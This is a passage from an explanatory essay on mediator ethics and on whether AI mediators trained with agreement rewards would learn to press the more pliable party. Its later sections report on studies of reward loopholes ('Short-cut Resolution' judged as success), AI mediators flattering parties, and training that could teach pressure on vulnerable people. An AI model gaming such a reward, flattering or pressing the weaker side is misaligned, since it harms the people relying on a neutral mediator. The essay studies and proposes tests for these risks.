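| Florida | She may discuss the merits and possible outcomes, but not how the court hearing the case will rule |
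| American Bar Association, 2025 | Yes, but she should not say that settling is in a party's best interest |
| England and Wales, family cases | Not to influence the outcome, though with consent she may warn that a court might not approve a deal |

Waldman gives the example of a mediator who predicts damages of $250,000 to $500,000. The 2025 opinion allows the mediator to share this prediction, but not to add that accepting $400,000 would be in the party's best interest. Waldman doubts that this distinction matters much, since the mediator may still supply information that makes the answer obvious. An honest forecast can help a party more than silence, as it would have helped the landlord in Alfini's panel discussion. The greater danger is that the mediator will exaggerate the forecast because she wants a deal.

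**A false last offer.** A lawyer negotiating for a client may bluff about how much the client would pay, because everyone expects it. The American Bar Association holds that a lawyer acting as mediator may not do this, because the parties trust a neutral person and are not on their guard. The mediator can report that David calls $40,000 his final offer, but she must not vouch for it if she knows he will pay more. In 2006, the association's ethics committee took a less strict view, that mediators need not be more truthful than negotiating lawyers.

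Under the stricter view, some familiar techniques are questionable. In the car accident case, the mediator offered to give the insurer a misleading reason for the injured man's lower demand. Waldman raises a similar problem, in which a party that doesn't want to look weak asks the mediator to present its proposal as her own. Waldman suggests the mediator say that the idea "emerged" in discussion, which is true but doesn't tell the other side whose idea it was.

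A Florida mediator who threatens to report someone to the judge is being coercive, and also misleading, because she could not properly carry out the threat. She may tell the court whether the parties reached a full agreement, a partial one or none, or adjourned. Unless the parties consent in writing, she may add nothing else about the mediation, and she may not give her opinion on whether anyone negotiated in good faith. The threat would be more realistic in the California counties where mediators recommend custody arrangements to judges. Under the 2025 family standards, mediators should explain at the start that mediation differs from that kind of process.

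None of these codes limits how late a mediation can run. Florida's mediators must schedule enough time for people to decide freely, and must stop if someone can no longer take part meaningfully. Under the family standards, mediators should offer the parties time to reflect before they sign. So a mediator who keeps a tired party past midnight is probably within the rules if she reminds everyone that they can go home, and means it. If she can see that one party is too exhausted to follow the terms, she should stop even if that party wants to carry on. But a mediator who badly wants a settlement has little reason to check whether anyone is that tired.

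### The Valchines' settlement

One Florida divorce mediation involved both a forecast and a threat, and lasted between seven and eight hours. Kalliope and David Valchine attended it under a court order in August 1999. Both had lawyers there, and Kalliope also brought her brother. She wanted to keep the couple's frozen embryos, but the 23-page agreement they signed required her to give them to David for disposal. A month later she asked the court to set the agreement aside.

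According to the appeal opinion in *Vitakis-Valchine v. Valchine* (Stevenson, 2001), the wife testified that the mediator told her the trial judge would order the embryos destroyed. She said he also told her that he would report to the judge that the talks had failed because of her, and that she could sign and still object to any of the terms at the final hearing.

According to Kalliope, the mediator said David's pensions were worth only about $200 a month and fighting for them would cost at least $70,000. She said she would have gone to trial if the mediator had told her a trial might cost as little as $15,000. Near the end, the mediator gave everyone five minutes to finish because his daughter was leaving for law school. Kalliope later worked out that she had lost about $34,000, not counting the pensions.

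Florida law does not normally let someone escape a contract because an outsider coerced them, and the courts found that David and his lawyer had done nothing wrong. The appeal court made an exception for court-ordered mediation, where it regarded the mediator as an agent of the court. It thought it would be "unconscionable" to enforce a settlement obtained through such a mediator's coercion or other improper tactics. It sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the mediator had substantially broken the rules and whether that had led to the agreement.

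Kalliope lost. The trial court found no misconduct or coercion, and the appeal court upheld its decision in 2006. She then argued that David had changed his mind and would let her have the embryos. Stevenson (2008), in *Vitakis v. Valchine*, held her to the original clause because the couple had not put any change in writing.

Tetunic (2018), in *The Irony of Mediator as Problem Maker*, reports that Florida's disciplinary board did reprimand the mediator in 2006 for giving his opinion on how the court would decide. The board was also concerned about the length of the session and the lack of breaks. It needed to find only that he had broken a rule, whereas Kalliope also had to show that the breach was substantial and had led to the settlement.

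### Why most challenges fail

James Coben and Peter Thompson collected 1,223 American court opinions about mediation from 1999 to 2003. Tetunic, who cites their work, notes that disputes over enforcing mediated agreements usually depend on ordinary contract questions such as fraud and mistake. Judges seldom ask whether the mediator respected the parties' self-determination. Tetunic concludes that challenges based on a mediator's misconduct rarely succeed.

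Courts generally presume that people who sign a clear agreement do so voluntarily, especially if they have a lawyer with them. In 2002, a federal appeals court held that a party whose lawyer was present could not rely on a mediator's prediction of a claim's value if the prediction rested on a fact the party could easily have checked. In 2013, a Florida appeals court reinstated an agreement that a trial judge had set aside. The woman challenging the agreement had complained that the mediator would not let her take it home to study over the weekend.

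In a Washington State case, a woman claimed in 1999 that the mediator had pressed her for the sake of his settlement rate, telling her she would ruin his record if she didn't sign. She lost because she had offered no evidence of coercion.

The lawyers who attended may not help either. Tetunic expects them to say the mediator behaved properly, because otherwise they would have to explain why they did not step in. A party whose lawyer was keen to settle could therefore have no useful witness.

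Courts do not set aside a settlement just because it was a bad bargain. In a dispute over an estate, the Florida District Court of Appeal (2013) repeated that judges should look only for fraud, coercion or misrepresentation in the exchange of evidence.

The challenges that succeed tend to involve something more blatant or easier to prove. In Tennessee, a mother accepted $8,750 in unpaid child support from a "mediator" who turned out to be the father's friend. He had falsely claimed a connection with the court and persuaded her to dismiss her lawyer. The court set the agreement aside for fraud. In New York, an employee claiming age discrimination signed after a five-hour mediation in which the mediator said the offer would expire when the session ended. The court refused to enforce the agreement because a federal statute entitled him to a reasonable period to consider it, so he did not have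 to prove coercion.

Confidentiality can keep the best evidence out of court. Florida's statute, in the Florida Senate's *Mediation Alternatives to Judicial Action* (2026), lets a party reveal what someone said in mediation to show legal grounds for undoing the settlement or to support a complaint of professional misconduct. California is much stricter. JAMS's *Truth, Confidentiality and the Case for Mediation* describes the state's protection for private mediation as near-absolute and argues that this lets people speak candidly. This protection also makes it harder to prove that the mediator lied.

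A party usually cannot sue the mediator either. In Florida, mediators in court-ordered cases have the same immunity as judges. Many other mediators are immune too, unless they act in bad faith, maliciously or with wanton disregard for someone's rights.

That leaves a disciplinary complaint, which may get the mediator punished but won't change the settlement. Tetunic reports that complaints about mediators in court-ordered cases have increased. The increase may mean that more mediators are pressing people to settle, or just that there are more mediations and people know the rules better.

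### Has self-determination thinned?

Welsh (2001) argues in *The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* that courts have changed what self-determination means. Many early supporters of modern mediation expected the parties to talk to each other, choose the standards that mattered to them and devise their own solutions. In court programmes, the parties mostly choose among the options their lawyers produce. They still make the final decision, but Welsh thinks aggressive mediators threaten even that.

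Her main example is a lawsuit by the parents of Travis Allen, a boy whom a police officer shot dead. Their lawyer said that the mediator must have told them 40 times that they had no chance and that the case would destroy their family. When they objected to the written agreement, the mediator reportedly harangued them for another hour and a half, and they signed. A federal judge criticised them for attacking the mediation process, and a Texas court later held the agreement enforceable. The president of a local mediators' association said publicly that what some people might consider "a little bullying" was part of how mediation works.

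Welsh expected ethics codes to do little about this. Courts rarely find that judges coerced parties at settlement conferences unless the judges made outright threats or imposed penalties, and she thought courts would treat mediators the same way. She proposed that a mediated agreement become binding only after a three-day cooling-off period that the parties could not waive. A mediator could still criticise a party's case, but a party who settled only under pressure might back out during those three days. Mediators who wanted their settlements to last would then have a reason to make sure that both sides were content.

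The main objection to making settlements easier to undo is that most people want theirs to last. Tetunic acknowledges that someone who regrets a deal might invent complaints about the mediator. A successful claim against one's own lawyer usually brings only money, whereas proving the mediator's misconduct could cancel the agreement. The other party, who may have done nothing wrong, would then lose a settlement they had relied on. If this happened often, fewer people would mediate.

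A cooling-off period avoids much of this problem, because nobody has to accuse the mediator and the uncertainty ends after three days. But it would give hard bargainers another chance to make threats. The builder who settled at $50,000 could call the company on the second day and demand another $4,000. It would also do little for Goliath, who probably wouldn't learn within three days that David had been willing to pay more. And it might not protect a wife who is afraid of her husband, because she might spend the three days at home with him.

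A cooling-off period is most justified when someone without a lawyer has signed after a long session. Companies that regularly negotiate with lawyers need it less. Lawmakers could limit it to people without lawyers who sign after long sessions, much as the age discrimination statute protects employees without making every commercial deal less certain.

### Do these duties apply to AI mediators?

The codes described here impose duties on people. The 2025 family standards come closest to covering AI, since their definition of technology includes large language models and algorithmic decision-making tools. A mediator who uses such tools should understand their limits, get the parties' informed consent and regularly evaluate the ethical effects. But the standards treat AI as a tool for a human mediator. If a website offered mediation without one, it would be unclear who had to obey the rule against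 pressing people to settle.

Florida's statute has a similar gap, because it defines a mediator as a neutral "third person." A court might decide that the company running the software is that person, but the legislature has not said so. The American Bar Association's opinion on truthfulness applies only to lawyers. Utah Courts' *Rules of Court-Annexed Alternative Dispute Resolution* (2026) proposed extending the state's ethics code to the human facilitators who handle online disputes for its justice courts, which hear small claims.

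European law applies more directly to the software. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover an AI mediator that lied to a tenant about her landlord's final offer and caused her to lose her home. It probably would not cover one that was truthful but directed most of its effort to persuade at the tenant.

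Enforcement could be easier with an AI mediator than with a human one, because the software can record everything it tells each side. An investigator could then compare how hard it pressed the landlord and the tenant, which neither of them could do alone. But someone would have to decide who may read those records, and mediation's confidentiality rules exist largely to keep such records private.

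## Whether AI mediators rewarded for agreement would press the same way

After a mediation, complete records of an AI mediator's messages could show that it had pressed a tenant harder than her landlord. A developer would rather know beforehand whether its training method causes this.

### How an agreement reward works

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, gets a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. An agreement reward is a score that an AI mediator gets when the parties settle.

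Suppose a developer runs an AI mediator through the same simulated rent dispute eight times, scoring 1 for a settlement and 0 for an impasse. In four runs the mediator happens to press the tenant, and three of them settle. In the other four it presses the landlord, and only one settles. The average score is 0.5. Training makes the mediator more likely to repeat what it did in runs that scored above the average and less likely to repeat what it did in runs that scored below it. The mediator pressed the tenant in three of the four runs above the average and only one of the four below, so it will press the tenant more often, even though the scores didn't record who conceded.

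If the landlord had given way more easily, the same training would have taught the mediator to press him. AI mediators in general would follow the human pattern only if their score depends solely on agreement, training is good at finding what raises that score, and pressing the more pliable party is the easiest way to raise it.

Developers can make the score depend on the quality of an agreement as well as on reaching one. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by having it argue over moral and practical dilemmas with a copy of itself. The two copies took opposing characters, such as one that wanted to cut costs and one that wanted high quality. They scored zero if a second model judged that they had not agreed on a plan within seven turns. If they had agreed, they earned up to five points, depending on how well the plan served a goal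 called Collective Agency, roughly the growth of everyone's capacity to act. After this training, the model was much better at resolving conflicts. A developer could score a mediator in a similar way, so that a poor agreement earned less than a good one.

### A mediator trained to finish disputes

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, trained an AI mediator with a reward close to one for reaching agreement. They took 972 cases from 15 Chinese books on mediation, mostly disputes between neighbours, at work, within families and over land, and had language models rewrite them as dialogues. Language models also played the parties, each with an identity, a situation and a list of claims.

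For each of the mediator's turns, a small planner chose one of 11 strategies, such as explaining the law, asking someone to see the other side's view, or bringing in a friend or relative to help. A language model then wrote the mediator's words. The planner first learned to imitate the strategies in the rewritten cases, then trained on 1,000 simulated mediations. After each of the mediator's turns, another model classified the dispute as worse, unchanged, improved or explicitly resolved, and the planner's score depended on that classification.

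This practice raised the success rate from 77% to 91% and cut the average length from 11.6 turns to 10.3, but it barely increased how far the parties' attitudes shifted. Wei and colleagues rated each party on a four-step scale from denying any responsibility to accepting a settlement. The average party moved 0.97 steps before the planner had practised and 0.99 afterwards. An untrained mediator that used feedback from another model moved the parties further (1.09 steps) but settled only 77% of cases. The researchers attribute the planner's small gain in attitude change to the reward, which gave it no explicit credit for changing attitudes.

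Many more cases settled, even though the parties hardly moved any further. Perhaps the planner learned to get a few hesitant people to take the last step. It may also have learned what the judge would accept as a resolution, since a model's judgement decided both the score in training and the success rate in testing.

Wei and colleagues call one problem of this kind "Short-cut Resolution". A mediator gets a superficial agreement that leaves some claims unaddressed, and the judge counts the dispute as resolved. In their example, two cats attacked Mrs Qiu's dog, and when she kicked them they bit and scratched her legs. The cats' owner, Mr Li, would accept only partial responsibility. Mrs Qiu said she would compromise but needed him to cover her costs fairly. The mediator replied that Mr Li bore the main responsibility and that both had agreed to compromise, then ended the session. The mediation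 got full marks, although nobody had said what Mr Li would pay.

The mediator in that example was an ordinary version of ChatGPT that had not been trained on this reward, so the example shows a loophole in the scoring but doesn't show that a trained mediator would exploit it. A mediator that did learn to exploit it would hurt one side more than the other, even if it pressed nobody, because a vague agreement favours whoever benefits from leaving things as they are. Here that is Mr Li, who keeps his money until somebody names a figure, while Mrs Qiu has already paid the doctor.

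The planner trained on the reward took two more turns to mediate the same dispute and got a clearer result. Mrs Qiu began by demanding that Mr Li cover all her medical costs and ended by accepting part of them. Both parties moved the full three steps on the researchers' scale, because it measures how far people come toward accepting a settlement. An injured woman who drops part of her claim therefore improves the score as much as a cat owner who admits fault. The researchers also average the score over both parties, so it is 1.5 whether one moves three steps and the other none, or one moves two and the other one. So even the measure that Wei and colleagues added to catch bad settlements cannot show who gave way.

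Their design also gave the planner little chance to learn whom to press. The planner chose only the type of strategy, while a language model that did not learn from the reward decided what to say and to whom. Training the whole mediator on the same reward would give it much more freedom to single out one party.

### Is the pliable party the easiest source of agreement?

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built simulations from 330 civil disputes in a database run by China's Supreme People's Court and varied how stubborn the parties were. A language model played everyone involved. The mediator followed written instructions and was not trained to reach agreement. A mediation succeeded only if every party said it accepted the final proposal, which makes a vague ending like Mr Li's harder to count as a success.

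The researchers assigned a style of handling conflict to either one party or all of them. For example, accommodating parties put the other side's interests first, while competing parties pursued their own.

| Assigned style | Success, one party has it | Success, all parties have it | Satisfaction out of 100, all parties have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 55 |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% | 53 |
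| Compromising | 95% | 99% | 59 |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% | 61 |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% | 45 |
| Competing | 29% | 11% | 35 |

One accommodating party raised the success rate by six percentage points, while one competing party lowered it by 53. Disputes with an accommodating party mostly settle anyway, so a mediator rewarded for agreements would gain most by learning to settle those with a competing party.

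Reinforcement learning may concentrate on the same disputes. In the method that Anantaprayoon and colleagues used, the system learns only from differences between its attempts at the same problem. If the mediator were rewarded only for agreement, it would learn nothing from a dispute that settled in all eight attempts or in none. It would learn from disputes that sometimes settle, and many of these will have one stubborn party and one who might still give a little more.

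In such a dispute, the mediator can either persuade the stubborn party to compromise or get the other party to accept worse terms. Chen and colleagues do not report which party made concessions in the 29% of cases that settled with one competing party.

Which approach earns a mediator more reward in training may depend on the language model playing the parties. In a follow-up on 100 disputes in which everyone had a competing style, Chen and colleagues let the parties reconsider their approach after each turn. The success rate rose from 18% to 44% when GLM-4-Plus ran the simulation, but only from 8% to 9% when DeepSeek-V3 did. A mediator trained on the DeepSeek parties would learn that pressing a stubborn party is useless, and might apply that lesson to people who could have changed their minds.

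The opposite problem can arise if simulated parties settle too easily. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that language models acting as buyers often put getting a deal ahead of getting a good price. Before any training in bargaining, they accepted bad offers within a few turns, revealed their private limits, and sometimes went over budget to close a sale. If both simulated parties behave like this, a mediator can get agreements without learning much about pressing either one.

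Chen and colleagues also think that accommodating parties may agree outwardly while staying unhappy. When all the parties were accommodating, 97% of cases settled, but satisfaction was about five points lower than among compromising parties. This gap would be worrying for anyone planning to reward agreement alone, but the evidence for it is weak. With GLM-4-Plus, the gap was only two points, and accommodating parties settled less often than compromising ones (75% against 87%). Legal experts who rated the parties' satisfaction in a sample of the mediations agreed only modestly with the model's ratings, or with each other's.

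The mediator's turns were limited in both sets of simulations. Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *PROMEDIATE*, ran much longer negotiations, some lasting up to three hours, using six teaching exercises from Harvard Law School. They scored how closely the parties agreed at the start and at the end. When everyone was accommodating, agreement rose by 18.7 points without a mediator and by 22.6 with the more sophisticated of two AI mediators. When everyone was competing, it rose by 6.8 points without a mediator and by 10.7 with that mediator. The mediator added about four points in both cases, so it helped accommodating groups no more than competing ones. When the parties avoided difficult subjects, agreement rose less with the mediator (13.3 points) than without it (17.5).

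These groups shared a single style, and the scores average over every pair of parties, so they do not show whether a mediator would pick out the most pliable person in a mixed group. Liu and colleagues noticed that agreement often fell just after an intervention that a model had rated highly. Sometimes the parties rejected good advice. At other times the mediator had exposed a hidden disagreement, which may be necessary before people can resolve it.

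A mediator rewarded for how close the parties are after each turn could learn to leave awkward subjects alone, much like the mediator who told Linda that the past was not up for discussion. Wei and colleagues reduce this risk by giving later turns almost as much weight as the current one, so a mediator can still score well after a turn that drives the parties apart if an agreement follows soon enough.

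### Software has more time

In the earlier worked example, the mediator had to press the claimant only because time was short. An AI mediator can easily keep sending messages for a week, so a reward for agreement might not by itself lead it to press the party who concedes faster.

Developers often create a deadline anyway, because long conversations make training slow and expensive. Wei and colleagues stopped each mediation after 20 turns. Anantaprayoon and colleagues chose a limit of seven after finding that shorter limits led to many more failures. A mediator trained under such a limit might keep pressing the more pliable party to settle quickly, even when it later works with people who have plenty of time. Time can also be limited outside training, because real parties get tired and stop replying.

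### Trades instead of concessions

A mediator can also raise its settlement rate by finding a trade that requires neither side to give up much. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested whether AI mediators do this in disputes involving real people. They recruited 164 people online to each play a seller in a dispute with an AI buyer, who had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and said it was the wrong one. The two sides had posted bad reviews of each other. They argued over a refund, the reviews and apologies. The mediator was an AI system in 55 disputes and an untrained person in 50, and the other 59 had no mediator.

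Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each one mattered. The buyer gave 57 points to a full refund and 14 to keeping its bad review up. Suppose a seller gives 20 points to avoiding a refund and 60 to getting that review removed. If the seller pays the refund and the buyer removes the review, the seller gets 60 points on those two issues and the buyer gets 57. If the seller keeps the money and the review stays up, the seller gets 20 and the buyer gets 14.

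The AI mediator suggested trades after 38% of the parties' messages, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, sellers scored more points with the AI mediator than with a human one. Buyers' scores and joint scores also appeared higher, but those estimates were less certain. These results show no sign that the AI mediator got agreements by taking more from one side. However, a walkout counted as zero points, so the higher scores may partly reflect more agreements instead of better terms.

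The difference in agreement rates was too small to be sure of. The parties walked away in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. The human mediators earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3 only if the parties agreed, and the bonus was larger when the deal captured more of the value available to both sides. If the bonus made them press harder, it did not visibly help them get more agreements.

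The AI mediator was not trained to reach agreement in these disputes. Its instructions were to stay neutral and guide the parties toward a voluntary agreement, and it could see both parties' points, which human mediators usually have to guess. So the experiment shows that an AI mediator can look for trades, and a reward could encourage that. The experiment doesn't test whether the mediator would keep looking for trades if pressing one side worked just as well.

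A developer could reward an AI mediator for the parties' combined points, as the human mediators' bonus did. That would favour trades over concessions when the parties have something to trade. When they are arguing only about a sum of money, every amount gives the same total, so the bonus would not discourage the mediator from pressing the more pliable side.

### An AI that agrees with everyone

AI systems also tend to tell people they are right, which works against pressing anyone. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, studied conversations that prepare someone for mediation. They asked 38 students to imagine a dispute with two roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to an AI mediator for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional human mediator.

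The AI and human mediators both increased the students' trust and their confidence in a good outcome. But 36.6% of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages, and students often commented that the AI was too positive. Students who had talked to the AI rated the issues as more important afterwards than before, by 0.20 on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a person rated them as less important, by 0.36. Bergen and Kraus take this as a sign that the AI had hardened students' positions.

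That is plausible, but the groups were small, and someone can decide that quiet hours matter more and still be as willing to trade them away. No negotiation followed, so nobody knows whether the students would have conceded less.

If flattery does make people less willing to compromise, rewarding an AI mediator for agreements should train it out of flattering everyone, because doing so would settle fewer cases. But the mediator might still praise a party who was never going to compromise, which would keep that party in the talks, and express doubts only to a party who might. It would then behave much like human mediators who accommodate a difficult person and press the calm one.

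Instructions alone can reduce flattery. Bergen and Kraus told a second version of the AI mediator to affirm people less and challenge vague answers, and the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8% in conversations with 22 new students. The increase in trust was no longer statistically clear, so people may like this version less even if it prepares them better.

The study also suggests that AI mediators could be good at finding the pliable party. One part of the system estimated each student's priorities, mood and willingness to cooperate from what they typed. Its estimates of the students' preferences had 36% less error than the human mediators'. An AI mediator that read people this well could press whoever had unrealistic expectations, but if it were rewarded for agreement, it would have more reason to press whoever was likely to give in.

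### Rewards that record who gained

Developers who train AI systems to negotiate for one side have to score what that side gets, so their rewards reflect concessions. They also have to decide how to score a failed negotiation.

Liu, Chen and colleagues gave their AI buyer a score equal to its share of the gap between its budget and the seller's lowest price. Walking away scored zero, and a deal above the budget scored less than zero. At first the buyer learned to open with very low offers and deadlocked with sellers. Later it learned to persuade them and reached deals again.

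Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, put more weight on reaching a deal. Their AI seller scored between 0 and 1 for a deal, depending on how good the terms were for it, but lost 0.3 if there was no deal. Even the worst possible contract therefore scored higher than no deal.

A penalty like this makes a negotiator more pliable. Suppose a buyer has offered terms worth 0.2 to the seller, and the seller could hold out for terms worth 0.5. If failing to reach a deal scores 0, holding out is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 40%. If failing to reach a deal scores −0.3, the chance has to be above about 63%.

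Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers did not become easy to beat, however. The larger ones learned to open with detailed terms that favoured them, and scored better than before training. But if an AI seller with this penalty met an AI buyer without one, a mediator would probably find the seller easier to move. The seller would be the pliable party because of a penalty its developer chose, even if the company it worked for was rich and in no hurry.

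Tabacof and Joglekar also cite work by Bergemann and colleagues in which reinforcement learning restored the rate of deals but reduced the surplus, the gain from making a deal. So the agreement rate can rise while the terms get worse, even when the reward is supposed to take the terms into account.

Another option is to train a mediator on what the parties think of it. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* with an AI facilitator, which helps a group hold a discussion. Language models drew up rules for the facilitator from the transcripts, participant feedback and outcomes of 432 conversations. They then improved the rules by comparing possible interventions, using a judge that the researchers had checked against human opinions.

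The researchers tested the new facilitator on 154 new groups of three. Each group did three tasks, one of which was to divide real money under rules that gave the members unequal bargaining power. The new groups reported less friction than earlier groups whose facilitator had followed instructions written by the researchers (1.42 versus 1.60 on a five-point scale). The new facilitator also spoke about a quarter less often. Some members of the earlier groups had complained that their facilitator was rushed and pushy.

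But the new groups agreed slightly less often. They chose a charity unanimously 84% of the time, down from 88%, and agreed on a valid division of the money 77% of the time, down from 85%. These differences could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did not assign people to the two facilitators at random. Still, a developer who chose between the two facilitators by agreement rate would have kept the pushier one.

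### How to test it

None of these studies measured which party conceded more under a mediator trained on agreement. Wei and colleagues trained a mediator on a reward close to agreement but averaged over the parties. Chen and colleagues varied how pliable the parties were but did not train the mediator.

Combining the two designs would test this directly. Researchers would run the same simulated disputes twice, swapping which party was more pliable. They would do this with an untrained mediator, one trained with a reward for agreement alone, and one trained with a reward that also depended on the terms.

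Suppose a tenant and a landlord are arguing over a $2,000 deposit. The tenant would accept as little as $500 and the landlord would return as much as $1,500. The results might look like this:

| Mediator | Tenant gets, if tenant is more pliable | Tenant gets, if landlord is more pliable | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $900 | $1,100 | $200 | $1,000 |
| Has learned to press whoever gives way | $700 | $1,300 | $600 | $1,000 |
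| Has learned to favour tenants | $1,100 | $1,300 | $200 | $1,200 |

The comparison with an untrained mediator is needed because pliable people tend to get worse terms whoever is mediating. If training on agreement widened the gap from $200 to $600, the mediator would have learned to exploit pliability. If the gap stayed the same but the average moved, it would have learned to favor one side. Without the swap, a researcher who saw only the tenant getting $700 could not tell which it had learned.

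The researchers should also count the messages that press each party, because a mediator might press both sides equally and still get more from the pliable one. They could have done the same with the students who mediated between the New York and Boston managers. They should make the poorer party pliable in some disputes and the richer party in others, to tell whether the mediator responds to weakness or to willingness to move. They should also vary the time limit. If the gap nearly vanished when the mediator had 200 turns instead of 20, a developer could fix much of the problem by allowing more turns.

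Simulated tenants have no real money at stake, so an experiment with people would be more convincing. It could use Hale and Gratch's dispute over the jersey, with people playing both the buyer and the seller. The researchers could promise the buyer $2 if the talks failed and the seller nothing, then reverse the payments for the next pair. The person promised nothing would have more reason to give way, and the researchers would know roughly the worst deal each person should accept.
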